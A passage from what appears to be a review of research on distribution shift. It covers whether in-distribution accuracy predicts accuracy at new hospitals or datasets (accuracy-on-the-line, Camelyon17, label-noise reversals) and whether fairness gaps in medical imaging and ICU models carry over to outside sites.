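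On CIFAR-10, models stayed on the line regardless of how they had reached their ID accuracy. Changing the training settings, stopping training at a different point, or training on anywhere from 1,000 images to the full 50,000 only moved them along it.

### Rescaled accuracy

The R² values above are for rescaled accuracies. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line on the ordinary percentage scale can hold only over a limited range. A one-point gain also removes a larger share of the errors when accuracy is already high. Going from 98% to 99% removes half of the errors, while going from 60% to 61% removes one in forty.

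Miller and colleagues used the probit (Φ⁻¹) to transform accuracies. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and the probit turns that probability back into z. It converts an accuracy of 50% to 0, 80% to 0.84, 90% to 1.28 and 99% to 2.33, which stretches the top of the scale.

The linear relation does not depend on the probit rescaling. For CIFAR-10.2, a second re-collection of CIFAR-10, R² was 0.98 with ordinary percentages and rounded to 1.0 with the probit. The rescaling also leaves the order of the models unchanged, so it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which model is best.

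### What older theory allowed

Earlier theory on training with one kind of data and testing on another gave bounds of the form

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d

where d measures how far apart the two sources are. If d is 0.2, a model with 90% ID accuracy may score anywhere from 70% to 100% on the outside data, and a model with 80% anywhere from 60% to 100%. The weaker model could come out ahead. Such a bound predicts OOD accuracy closely only if d is small, which means that the two accuracies are nearly equal.

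In the experiments, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy even though the two were often far apart. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a single slope and offset on the probit scale predict OOD accuracy to within one percentage point. The conjecture applies only to models trained on ID data alone by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method of minimising average error. Where it holds, a developer can choose the best model for the outside data by picking the one that does best on the ID test.

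### A case where the line follows from the mathematics

The researchers also derived the line for a simplified case. In medical terms, an image is a list of d numbers, x, and its label y is +1 for ill and −1 for healthy, with both equally common. At the first hospital, the images of ill patients follow a normal distribution centred on a point μ, and those of healthy patients one centred on −μ. Each of the d numbers varies independently around its centre with standard deviation σ.

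A linear classifier has a list of weights, θ. It multiplies each number in the image by its weight, adds up the products, and calls the patient ill if the total, θ·x, is positive. It is right whenever y(θ·x) is positive. That quantity has a normal distribution with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. The chance that it is positive is therefore

ID accuracy = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

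At the second hospital, the centre for ill patients is αμ + βΔ, the centre for healthy patients is the negative of that, and the standard deviation is γσ. The number α says how much of the original difference between ill and healthy images remains. Δ is a random direction of length 1, along which ill and healthy images differ in a new way, and β is the size of that new difference. Putting the new values into the formula for accuracy and taking the probit of both sides gives

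Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first term on the right is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term is the deviation from it, and depends on how closely the classifier's weights line up with Δ. Two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is typically about 1/√d. More exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation is no larger than

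(β/(γσ)) · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / d )

Suppose the slope is 0.7 and the deviation is negligible. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 81.5%. For a model with 80% ID accuracy, the probit falls from 0.84 to 0.59, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 72.2%. Both models lose about eight points, and the first remains more accurate.

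In a simulation, Miller and colleagues used this slope with 100,000 dimensions, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.032. The formula gives a typical deviation of 0.05 on the probit scale, which would move the 81.5% by a little over one point. With 1,000 dimensions and the other values unchanged, the typical deviation would be 0.5, and the model with 90% ID accuracy could easily score 65% or 92% at the second hospital.

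The result assumes that Δ is independent of the model. This holds for a classifier trained only on the first hospital's data if the new direction is drawn at random, but not if someone chooses the direction based on the classifier's weights. Miller and colleagues also simulated a Δ chosen this way, pointing it directly against one classifier and shortening it from 1 to 0.03. By the formula, this lowers the probit by 0.47, so a model with 90% ID accuracy has an OOD accuracy of 66% instead of 81.5%.

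Hospitals' images differ in texture and brightness, and networks pick up both easily, as the experiments on identifying a film's source showed. These differences are not random directions, though they are not chosen to make a particular model fail. If every model relied on them equally, the deviation would be the same for all, and the whole line would move up or down. If some models rely on them more than others, models with the same ID accuracy can have very different OOD accuracy.

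### Pathology slides from an unseen hospital

Models did differ widely in accuracy on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node tissue slides from patients with breast cancer. The task is to classify whether the centre of a small square patch of a slide contains tumour. The training set had 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals. The ID test used 33,560 other patches from the same 30 slides, and the OOD test used 85,054 patches from ten slides at another hospital. Half of the patches in each set contained tumour, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

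Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the unseen hospital, so a buyer there who relied on the ID figure could get a model that did no better than chance.

Miller and colleagues changed the training in several ways to look for the cause.

| Models trained on Camelyon17 | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained fully from scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
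| Stopped at the best ID validation score | – | 0.77 |
| Stopped at the best score on separate outside data | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Random colour changes during training | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging each model over ten random seeds did not change R², so random variation between training runs does not explain the spread. Pretraining weakened the relation further. Random colour changes raised R² the most, and also raised average OOD accuracy. They were designed to imitate how slides vary in appearance between hospitals, because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. This result fits the explanation that some models depended on colour more than others. However, Miller and colleagues caution that all the models in this group had high ID accuracy, and weaker ones might not follow the same line.

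They also suspect that the small number of slides contributes to the scatter. Patches from one slide show the same piece of tissue with the same stain, so the 85,054 test patches carry much less information than that many independent images would. To see whether this could matter, the researchers built test sets of 10,000 images by repeatedly altering a smaller number of CIFAR photographs of cats and aeroplanes. The points scattered widely around the line when each class had only one or two original photographs, but the fit was much better with a hundred or more. Repetitive training images weakened the fit far less, and R² was still 0.89 with only two originals per class in the training set.

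The ID test may also be part of the problem, since its patches come from the same slides as the training patches. An earlier version of the wildlife dataset had a similar flaw, with photographs from the same burst, often showing the same animal in the same place, in both the training set and the ID test. In that version, the relation between ID and OOD scores was much weaker, and the pretrained models had similarly high ID scores but widely varying OOD scores. A hospital's own test can have the same problem if films of one patient are in both the training set and the test set.

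Camelyon17 has one outside test hospital, with only ten slides, so it can't show how often medical models behave like this. Other medical evidence from the time was mixed. Miller and colleagues discuss a 2020 study by D'Amour and colleagues, which found that models with similar ID performance had different results on outside eye images. On skin images, the differences were statistically significant in only one of four tests, without a correction for multiple testing. Concurrent work on magnetic resonance imaging found linear trends. Three years later, Yang and colleagues found a strong positive relation for chest radiographs.

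### Noise that falls unevenly on the features

The simplified model also suggests when the line should fail. It assumes that the numbers in an image all vary equally, and that the second hospital changes this variation by the same factor everywhere. Suppose two models each use a single feature. Model A's feature has a centre at +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy patients, with a standard deviation of 1. Model B's feature is fainter but steadier, with centres at +0.2 and −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Model A has an ID accuracy of Φ(1), or 84%, and model B has an ID accuracy of Φ(2), or 98%.

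Suppose the second hospital's scanner adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features. Because variances add, A's accuracy falls to Φ(1/√2), or 76%, and B's falls to Φ(0.2/√1.01), or 58%, so B is no longer the more accurate model. If the scanner had instead doubled the variance of each feature, A's accuracy would still fall to 76%, but B's would fall only to 92%, and B would remain more accurate.

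Miller and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10. When they added noise that affected every pixel equally and independently, R² was 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, meaning the same pattern of variation across pixels, R² rose to 0.93. Covariance is therefore one property that matters, but they do not offer it as a general explanation, and they could not predict which real shifts would produce a linear relation.

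A hospital without labelled images cannot plot accuracies to check whether the linear relation holds, but it can measure how often pairs of models agree, which needs no labels. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, proved that in this simplified setting, the further accuracy deviates from its line, the further agreement must deviate from its own. Scattered agreement could therefore be a sign that accuracy is off its line too, at least for shifts that resemble the ones in the theory.

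### Wrong labels that the model memorises

In the examples so far, the cause is in the images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that errors in the training labels can reverse the relation, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy.

In one experiment, networks classified handwritten digits as below 5 or not, and the researchers coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the answer. They also flipped some of the training labels at random and trained each network until it fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and answer. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were flipped, but OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when more were flipped.

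They repeated this with more than 400 networks on satellite images, in a version of the dataset where the region partly predicted the label. The relation was positive when the labels had no errors. When some labels were wrong, it became negative among networks that had memorised all the training labels. Among networks that had not, for example because training stopped early, it stayed positive but was weaker. The misleading feature therefore did not reverse the relation unless the networks also memorised wrong labels.

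This happens because the model can't fit a wrong label using the features that indicate the correct answer. It has to use other features of that image, and a large image always has some. Sanyal and colleagues call these nuisance features. Using them barely reduces accuracy on ID data, where they vary at random around their usual values. If the second source shifts many of them at once, the small effects add up.

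Their theorem makes this precise for linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier uses k nuisance features, each with a weight between τ and M in size. Let γ (unrelated to the γ above) measure how strongly the shift pushes against those weights, on average, let σ be the spread of the shift, and let C be the highest score the classifier gives any image. If C is less than kτγ, an image that it scored as positive changes to negative under the shift with probability at least

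1 − exp( −k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²) )

If the weights are 0.1, γ is 0.5, and σ and C are both 1, at least 71% of the positive images cross the decision boundary with 40 nuisance features, and more than 99.9% do with 100. Each feature adds the same push, while the random part of the shift largely cancels out, so using more nuisance features makes failure more likely.

More training data does not solve this. If 20% of labels are wrong, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels in total, and the classifier needs more nuisance features to fit them. In simulations with one real signal and 299 nuisance features, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy whenever some labels were wrong.

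Chest radiograph datasets seem vulnerable, given how often radiologists disagreed with their labels, but the risk is hard to judge. Sanyal and colleagues flipped labels at random, while software that reads reports tends to repeat the same mistakes, and a network can learn a consistent mistake without memorising individual films. The reversal appeared only in networks that fitted every training label, which developers can avoid by stopping training earlier.

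### Models that earlier studies left out

A study can find a reversal only if some of its models have lower ID but higher OOD accuracy than others. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies mostly left such models out.

They returned to Camelyon17 with ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained these last layers 1,000 times in total, using different seeds and one to ten passes through the data. They also trained 24,000 more last layers in groups, penalizing each layer for relying on the same features as others in its group. This yielded models that ordinary training rarely produces.

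For nearly all ten networks, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose over at least part of the range. The pattern was faint among the ordinary models, whose ID accuracies were close together, and much clearer among the more varied ones. In several plots, both accuracies rose together up to a point, after which OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy kept rising.

Teney and colleagues then plotted the same data the way an earlier study had, with all ten networks on one graph and only the ordinary models trained for ten passes. The falling pattern disappeared, leaving a vertical strip of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Studies that keep only the models with the highest ID accuracy have the same problem, because they discard the models that could reveal a trade-off.

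Teney and colleagues found reversals in four of five further datasets. In one of these, models sorted scientific abstracts by subject and were tested on abstracts from a different period. Another was an artificial set of bird photographs whose backgrounds were swapped between training and test. They suggest that mild shifts give a rising line, larger ones a vertical strip or no pattern, still larger ones a falling line, and extreme ones a flat line where every model fails. They call this ordering informal and say it is difficult to estimate how often reversals occur.

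On Camelyon17, the reversal matters more to developers than to buyers. It appears among versions of one network and mostly reflects how long each version was trained, which a developer can control. It may also explain why stopping at the best ID validation score made the relation so much closer in the 2021 experiments. A buyer comparing finished products from different developers would see something more like the vertical strip, and would learn little from the ID figures. Methods that build in knowledge about the task have beaten both the best ID accuracy and the best OOD accuracy in these experiments, so the trade-off is not a fixed limit.

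### Whether the line is a sign of robustness

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rising line doesn't show that shortcuts do little harm, because the usual outside tests don't change the shortcuts enough to expose them. Shortcuts raise ID accuracy, so if a test did change them enough, the best ID models should often do badly on it.

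Suppose model A uses only the lungs and is right for 80% of patients at both hospitals. Model B uses only a marker on the film, which matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients at the first hospital. If the marker matches for 85% at the second, B is still more accurate than A there, and the two points lie on a rising line even though B doesn't use the lungs at all. The plot reveals B's reliance on the marker only if the match falls below 80% at the second hospital. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* describes a similar condition, that non-causal correlations must reverse or become weak enough in the outside data.

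Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on such features, and show that the line disappears under these conditions. They found that most of the leading outside-data benchmarks still show the line. On many of these benchmarks, ordinary ERM training also often achieves the highest OOD accuracy, which would be surprising if the benchmarks penalized shortcuts, because ERM does nothing to discourage them. They recommend building tests around naturally occurring events that change the data, such as a pandemic. The German–NIH COVID-19 experiment shows how poorly a model that relies on the source of its data can perform on a suitable test.

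This argument limits what the line can prove, but the line is still useful for choosing a model. In the example, B would do better at a hospital where the marker matches for 85% of patients, as the ID ranking predicts. The ranking does not guarantee that B would do better at a third hospital that uses the marker differently.

A positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can also hide failures at a single hospital. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correlation can result from pooling dissimilar out-of-distribution cases, including some on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse.

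## 2021 to 2023: first signs that fairness does not carry over

Most of the accuracy studies described so far pooled all patients. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared error rates between patient groups and found that models wrongly classified patients in some groups as healthy more often than in others.

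They trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a combination of all three, which had 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They trained five networks on each of these four sets, using different random seeds, and tested them on other patients from the same source. The average AUROC across labels was between 0.81 and 0.86. They then set a single threshold for all patients, the one that maximised F1, and measured underdiagnosis by comparing the false positive rate for "No Finding" across patient groups. This is the share of patients with a finding whom the model labelled as having none.

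On MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and those with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates on CheXpert and the combined data. On ChestX-ray14, however, the highest rates were among men and patients over 80. Small numbers may partly explain this exception, since the oldest group had only 37 test films. The NIH hospital also admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying.

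In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) set the threshold so that the "No Finding" FPR was 20% across all patients. For Black patients, the rate was 3 percentage points higher on CheXpert and 5 points higher on MIMIC-CXR. Age gaps can be much larger. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a newer kind of model that learns from images paired with text had FPRs about 20 points apart for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

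Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that groups with a high FPR for "No Finding" tended to have a low FNR. They reasoned that random errors would have raised both rates, and concluded that the models selectively underdiagnosed these groups. But any group with generally higher "No Finding" scores will show the same pattern at a shared threshold, whatever the reason its scores are higher.

### Disease rates, labels and the shared threshold

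Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) raised the main objection in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*. They argue that differences in age, disease rates and labelling between the groups could produce such gaps, and that the study could not separate these causes. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also discussed confounding in a second published comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

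Different disease rates can produce a gap, just as they led the pneumonia networks to favour one hospital's films. In CheXpert, "No Finding" applies to 7% of White women over 40 and 21% of Black women under 40, so the odds are 0.075 and 0.27. If a network can estimate age and race from the film, it reduces its average error by starting from these different odds. If the shared threshold is a probability of 30%, the model will label one of the older women healthy only when the appearance of her lungs is at least 5.7 times as common among healthy patients as among ill ones. For one of the younger women, 1.6 times is enough. The model will therefore miss a larger share of ill patients among the younger women and wrongly flag a smaller share of healthy ones, which is the pattern Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues observed.

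Bernhardt and colleagues point out that developers can correct for this by resampling the data or adjusting thresholds, but not for labels that are wrong more often in one group. Suppose doctors missed a disease in some Black patients, and these patients were labeled healthy. A test with the same kind of labels may show no gap for a model that has learned the doctors' mistakes, and it will count correct answers as errors when a model does detect the disease.

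To check how much the make-up of the test data mattered, Glocker and colleagues resampled the test films so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease rates. The racial gaps for "No Finding" seemed to disappear on CheXpert and became much smaller on MIMIC-CXR. For pleural effusion, the models still detected a smaller share of cases in Black patients on both datasets, and their AUROC for this group was also lower on CheXpert. Differences between the patients therefore explain much of the racial gap for "No Finding" but not for pleural effusion.

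They also swapped the models, testing the Stanford model on Boston films and the Boston model on Stanford films. At each hospital, the other hospital's model showed largely the same gaps as the hospital's own, which suggests that the gaps depended more on the test patients than on the training data. If so, a gap measured at the first hospital partly reflects that hospital's patients, and a buyer with different patients may see a different gap.

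Labelling errors may explain some of the age gap. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist read 1,200 Boston reports that software had labelled "No Finding" and agreed with the label for only 64.1% of them. Agreement did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for the oldest patients and highest for those aged 18 to 40. The radiologist saw only the written reports, so this check could not detect bias in how the original doctors read the X-rays.

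Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had themselves warned about labels and disease rates. They rightly argue that missing more illness in one group harms its members whatever the cause. But the cause still matters for predicting the gap at another hospital, because patients' ages, disease rates and labelling differ between hospitals.

### Death in intensive care at ten US hospitals

*Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, 2022) measured both accuracy and fairness at hospitals the models had not been trained on. The models used health records instead of images to predict whether an intensive care patient would die in hospital. The data covered 70,126 stays at 179 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

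For the main comparison, the researchers took the ten hospitals with the most stays, drew 1,631 stays from each, and trained a logistic regression model at every hospital. These simple statistical models used 14 facts from the first day in intensive care, such as age and blood pressure. The researchers tested each model at the other hospitals and repeated the process with 100 random samples. They then grouped the hospitals into four US regions and did the same with 5,000 stays per region.

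The table gives the median for each measure, with the range of the middle half of the results in brackets.

| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.801 (0.778 to 0.832) | 0.804 (0.795 to 0.813) |
| Calibration slope | 0.853 (0.725 to 0.983) | 0.968 (0.904 to 1.018) |
| Racial gap in FNR, in points | 9.3 (4.6 to 16.8) | 4.0 (1.8 to 7.4) |

The calibration slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 if the predicted risks are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of deaths that the model missed, meaning that the patient's predicted risk was below the death rate at the test hospital. To measure the racial gap, the researchers grouped African American, Hispanic and Asian patients together and compared them with everyone else.

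The racial gap did not follow the same pattern as AUROC and calibration, so a hospital could not infer it from the usual accuracy checks. The model missed more deaths in the minority group for some pairs of hospitals and more in the majority group for others. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the relationship between race and clinical measurements differs between hospitals. In their analysis, race directly affected nine of the 14 facts, and four of those nine also varied between hospitals.

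Chance probably accounts for much of the variation too. If 6% of patients die, 1,631 stays include about 98 deaths. If a fifth of those deaths are in the minority group, its FNR is calculated from about 20 deaths. At an FNR of 25%, the standard error is then nearly 10 points, as large as the median gap. One of the ten hospitals had only 74 minority patients.

Singh and colleagues conclude that pooling hospitals by region made AUROC and calibration more stable but did not remove the racial gap. The median gap still fell by more than half, roughly what we would expect from larger samples if much of the original gap was noise. The estimates are imprecise even between regions. Models from the Northeast had a gap of 8.1 points in the West, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.8 to 19.7.

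### Skin conditions in the US, Colombia and Australia

Schrouff and colleagues started with a model that appeared fair. It uses up to six photographs of the skin and the patient's age and sex to suggest a diagnosis from 26 common conditions and an "other" category. They trained ten copies with different random seeds on 12,024 adult cases from a US teledermatology service. They then tested the copies on 1,924 other cases from that service, 1,843 cases from Colombia, and 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. They counted an answer as correct if the labelled condition was among the model's top three suggestions.

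| Age | US | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Largest gap, in points | 1.05 | 12.86 | 21.3 |

In Colombia, accuracy fell by about 7 points for the youngest adults and 19 for the oldest. The US results gave no sign of this gap, since accuracy there differed by only about a point across the four age groups.

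Other gaps hardly changed. The model was about equally accurate for women and men in both the US and Colombia. The largest gap between skin-tone groups was 6 points in the US and 5.5 in Colombia, although the group with the darkest skin had only 53 US test cases.

Older patients at the new site having conditions that are harder to identify could explain part of the growth in the age gap, but probably not all of it, because accuracy also changed within single conditions. Older women in Colombia did have more actinic keratosis (rough patches caused by sun damage) and less eczema than those in the US. But for seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, the largest difference between age groups was 4 points in the US and nearly 32 in Australia and New Zealand, where the model did better on older patients. Some of these comparisons involve few cases.

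### Testing which parts of the data shifted

To explain the change, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In their graph, age and sex (A) affect which skin condition a patient has (Y), and both A and Y affect the photographs (X). They added a variable S for the place the case came from, which is 0 for the US and 1 for Colombia. It can have three arrows:

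- S → A: the mix of ages and sexes differs.
- S → Y: a condition is more or less common among patients of the same age and sex, or doctors label it differently.
- S → X: the photographs differ even for patients of the same age and sex with the same condition.

For each variable U, the researchers tested whether

P(U given its causes, S = 0) = P(U given its causes, S = 1)

where the causes are the variables other than S with an arrow into U. If the two sides differ, S has its own arrow into U.

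Comparing the two places directly would be misleading. Suppose eczema affects 30% of young patients and 10% of old patients in both places, but 80% of the US patients are young, compared with 50% in Colombia. Eczema then affects 26% of US patients and 20% of Colombian patients overall, even though the rate at each age is the same. The test removes this effect by weighting patients so that each age group counts equally. The weighted rate is 20% in both places, so there is no arrow from S to Y.

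When there were many combinations of age and sex, the researchers got the weights from a classifier that predicts the place from age and sex. They then compared weighted averages on repeated random samples. Photographs contain too many numbers to compare one by one, so they instead compared the outputs of a model trained to diagnose the condition. As a check, they compared the US data with itself, and the test wrongly reported a difference about 2% to 8.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

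The test found that the US and Colombian data differed in all three ways. The Colombian patients were older, three of the 27 categories differed in frequency after weighting, and the photographs differed. Between the US and the Australian and New Zealand clinics, 25 of the 27 categories differed in frequency.

The test needs labelled cases from the new site, and its results depend on the assumed graph. It can also miss a shift if there are few cases or if the averages happen to match, so Schrouff and colleagues recommend using it to find possible problems, not to show that a variable is safe.

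### When fairness is guaranteed to transfer

Some measures are guaranteed to stay the same if certain arrows are absent. V stands for the model's inputs, which here are the photographs, age and sex, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Measure | Unchanged at the new site if |
|---|---|
| Error rate among patients with the same inputs | Y ⊥ S, given V |
| Demographic parity gap | V ⊥ S, given A |
| Equalised-odds gap | V ⊥ S, given Y and A |

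The first condition is that patients with the same photograph, age and sex have the same chance of each medical condition in both places. This fixes the error rate only for patients with the same inputs, so a group's average error can still change if the group comes to include more patients who are hard to diagnose. Demographic parity compares how often the model gives a positive result in each group, regardless of who is ill. It requires patients of the same age and sex to have the same mix of photographs in both places. For equalised odds, the mix has to be the same only among patients who also have the same medical condition.

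The next table applies these conditions to the dermatology graph.

| What differs between the places | Error, same inputs | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of ages and sexes | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Only how common conditions are at a given age and sex | No guarantee | No guarantee | Guaranteed |
| Only the photographs | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
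| All three | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

If eczema becomes more common among patients of the same age and sex, a given photograph is more likely to show eczema, which violates the first condition. More patients in the group also have photographs of eczema, which violates the second. The third condition still holds.

A change in the photographs breaks all three conditions. Suppose the second site's cameras make every rash look redder. The first condition fails because the same shade of red may indicate a severe rash at one site and a mild one at the other. The second and third fail because patients with the same age, sex and skin condition have different photographs at the two sites.

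Schrouff and colleagues call a shift in patients, labels and images together a compound shift. It meets none of the conditions because the images change. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) state in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* that most real-world shifts are compound. Even without a guarantee, a gap may stay the same, as the skin-tone gap nearly did in Colombia.

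Training on the US and the Australian and New Zealand cases together brought overall accuracy in Colombia closer to accuracy on the training sources, but the age gap in Colombia was still 11.4 points.

### Intensive care units within one hospital

For their second case, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on patients from the medical, surgical and trauma intensive care units at one Boston hospital to predict whether a patient would stay more than three days. They tested it on 10,442 patients from the hospital's cardiac surgery and coronary units. The table shows its accuracy.

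| | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| Women | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Men | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| Age 18–29 | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Age 30–44 | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| Age 45–64 | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| Age 65–89 | 76.6% | 77.2% |

Overall accuracy rose slightly, but the gap between the sexes grew from about 1 point to 2.7. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points. Accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was about 5 points lower than for the youngest group in the general units, but slightly higher in the cardiac units. Accuracy was lowest for the oldest patients in both. These changes are much smaller than those in dermatology, and the equalised-odds gap did not differ significantly between the two kinds of unit.

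The graph for this case also included earlier illnesses, treatments, and laboratory results and vital signs. The test showed direct effects of the type of unit on the mix of patients, their earlier illnesses and their treatments. It showed no direct effect on laboratory results and vital signs or on length of stay, but Schrouff and colleagues warn that it may have been too weak to detect one. They suspect that much of the shift comes from the reason for admission, which the model did not receive.

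They then tried to fix the age gap by adjusting the model's outputs to satisfy equalised odds across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from about 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units it rose to 11.4. The equalised-odds gap in the cardiac units also rose, from 0.05 to 0.16. Anyone who chose the adjusted model for the cardiac units because it was almost perfectly fair in the general units would have got the less fair model.

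### Bias-mitigation methods on unfamiliar data

That experiment tested one adjustment to one model. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared ordinary ERM training with ten methods meant to make models fairer or more robust, using more than 7,000 models trained on ten medical imaging datasets. Some methods show the model more examples from small groups, some penalise features that reveal the patient's group, and others concentrate on the group with the largest training error.

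The researchers ran external tests on two pairs of datasets. One pair was CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The other was two small sets of brain MRI scans, 550 in one and 110 in the other, from machines with different field strengths. The researchers chose each model using data from its training source, then tested it unchanged on the other dataset in the pair. They measured overall AUROC, AUROC in the worst-served group, and the AUROC gap between the best- and worst-served groups.

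No method was significantly better than ERM on any of the three measures, on either familiar or unfamiliar data. Some methods that ranked above ERM on familiar data ranked below it on unfamiliar data. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps and does not use patient groups, was the best method for overall and worst-group AUROC.

The external result is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of models. Zong and colleagues ranked the 11 methods on each combination of dataset pair and patient characteristic, then compared average ranks. The two pairs allow at most ten combinations, covering age, sex and, for the radiographs, race. With so few, two methods' average ranks would have to differ by nearly five places out of 11 for the difference to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily miss a modest benefit. The AUROC gap can also miss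 differences in FNR or FPR.

The rule for choosing the final version of a model made a clearer difference on familiar data. One rule was to consider only versions where no group could gain without another losing, and choose the one with the best AUROC for the worst-served group. Compared with choosing by overall performance, this significantly improved that group's results without significantly reducing overall AUROC.

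### Changed gaps and the order of models

These studies show that fairness gaps can change sharply at a new site, but a buyer choosing between models also needs to know whether the models' ranking by fairness gap changes. The ten copies of one skin model are too similar to test this, and the adjusted intensive care model provides only one example of a reversed ranking. Zong and colleagues had enough models, but they compared training methods by average rank and did not compare each model's gap at both hospitals.

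## 2024: 3,456 chest radiograph models tested at outside hospitals

Yang and colleagues compared the accuracy and fairness of 3,456 chest radiograph models at the training hospital and on outside data, using 16 combinations of diagnostic label and patient characteristic. AUROC at the training hospital correlated strongly with AUROC on outside data in all 16 combinations, while the fairness gaps in the two settings correlated strongly in about half.

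### Training and testing

Each model learned to detect one of four labels ("No Finding", pleural effusion, pneumothorax or cardiomegaly) on films from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. For each label, the researchers trained separate models for four patient attributes: age, sex, race, and sex and race together. They used six training methods, 12 randomly drawn settings of hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and three random seeds. That makes 4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 models, or 216 for each combination of label and attribute.

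One of the six methods was ERM, which is ordinary training. ReSample and GroupDRO reweight the training radiographs according to the patient's group. DANN and its variant CDANN penalise features that reveal the group, and the sixth method averages the network's weights during training. Training of each model stopped when the lowest AUROC of any group stopped improving. All the models were DenseNet-121 networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs.

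For each attribute, the researchers compared two groups large enough to give usable error rates. The first column of numbers below gives the number of films in the Boston test set. The last two columns are estimates, made by multiplying those counts by each group's disease rates in an earlier version of the paper, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

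| Attribute | Group | Test films | With effusion | With pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80–100 | 8,063 | 2,500 | 240 |
| | 18–40 | 7,319 | 590 | 260 |
| Sex | Women | 25,782 | 4,870 | 720 |
| | Men | 27,794 | 5,860 | 1,110 |
| Race | White | 32,732 | 7,860 | 1,310 |
| | Black | 8,279 | 1,110 | 150 |
| Sex and race | White men | 18,032 | 4,400 | 790 |
| | Black women | 5,027 | 650 | 75 |

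The fairness gap was the difference between the two groups in false-positive rate for "No Finding" and in false-negative rate for the three diseases. For age, the two groups were patients under 40 and those over 80, so the comparison leaves out everyone in between, who make up most of the patients.

In Boston, the best ERM models had gaps for all four attributes, and the largest age gaps reached 30 percentage points. To check whether differences in disease rates could explain the gaps, Yang and colleagues rebalanced the test films so that every combination of age and race had the same share of films and the same disease rate. Some gaps shrank, including the racial gap for "No Finding", as Glocker and colleagues had also found, but significant gaps remained.

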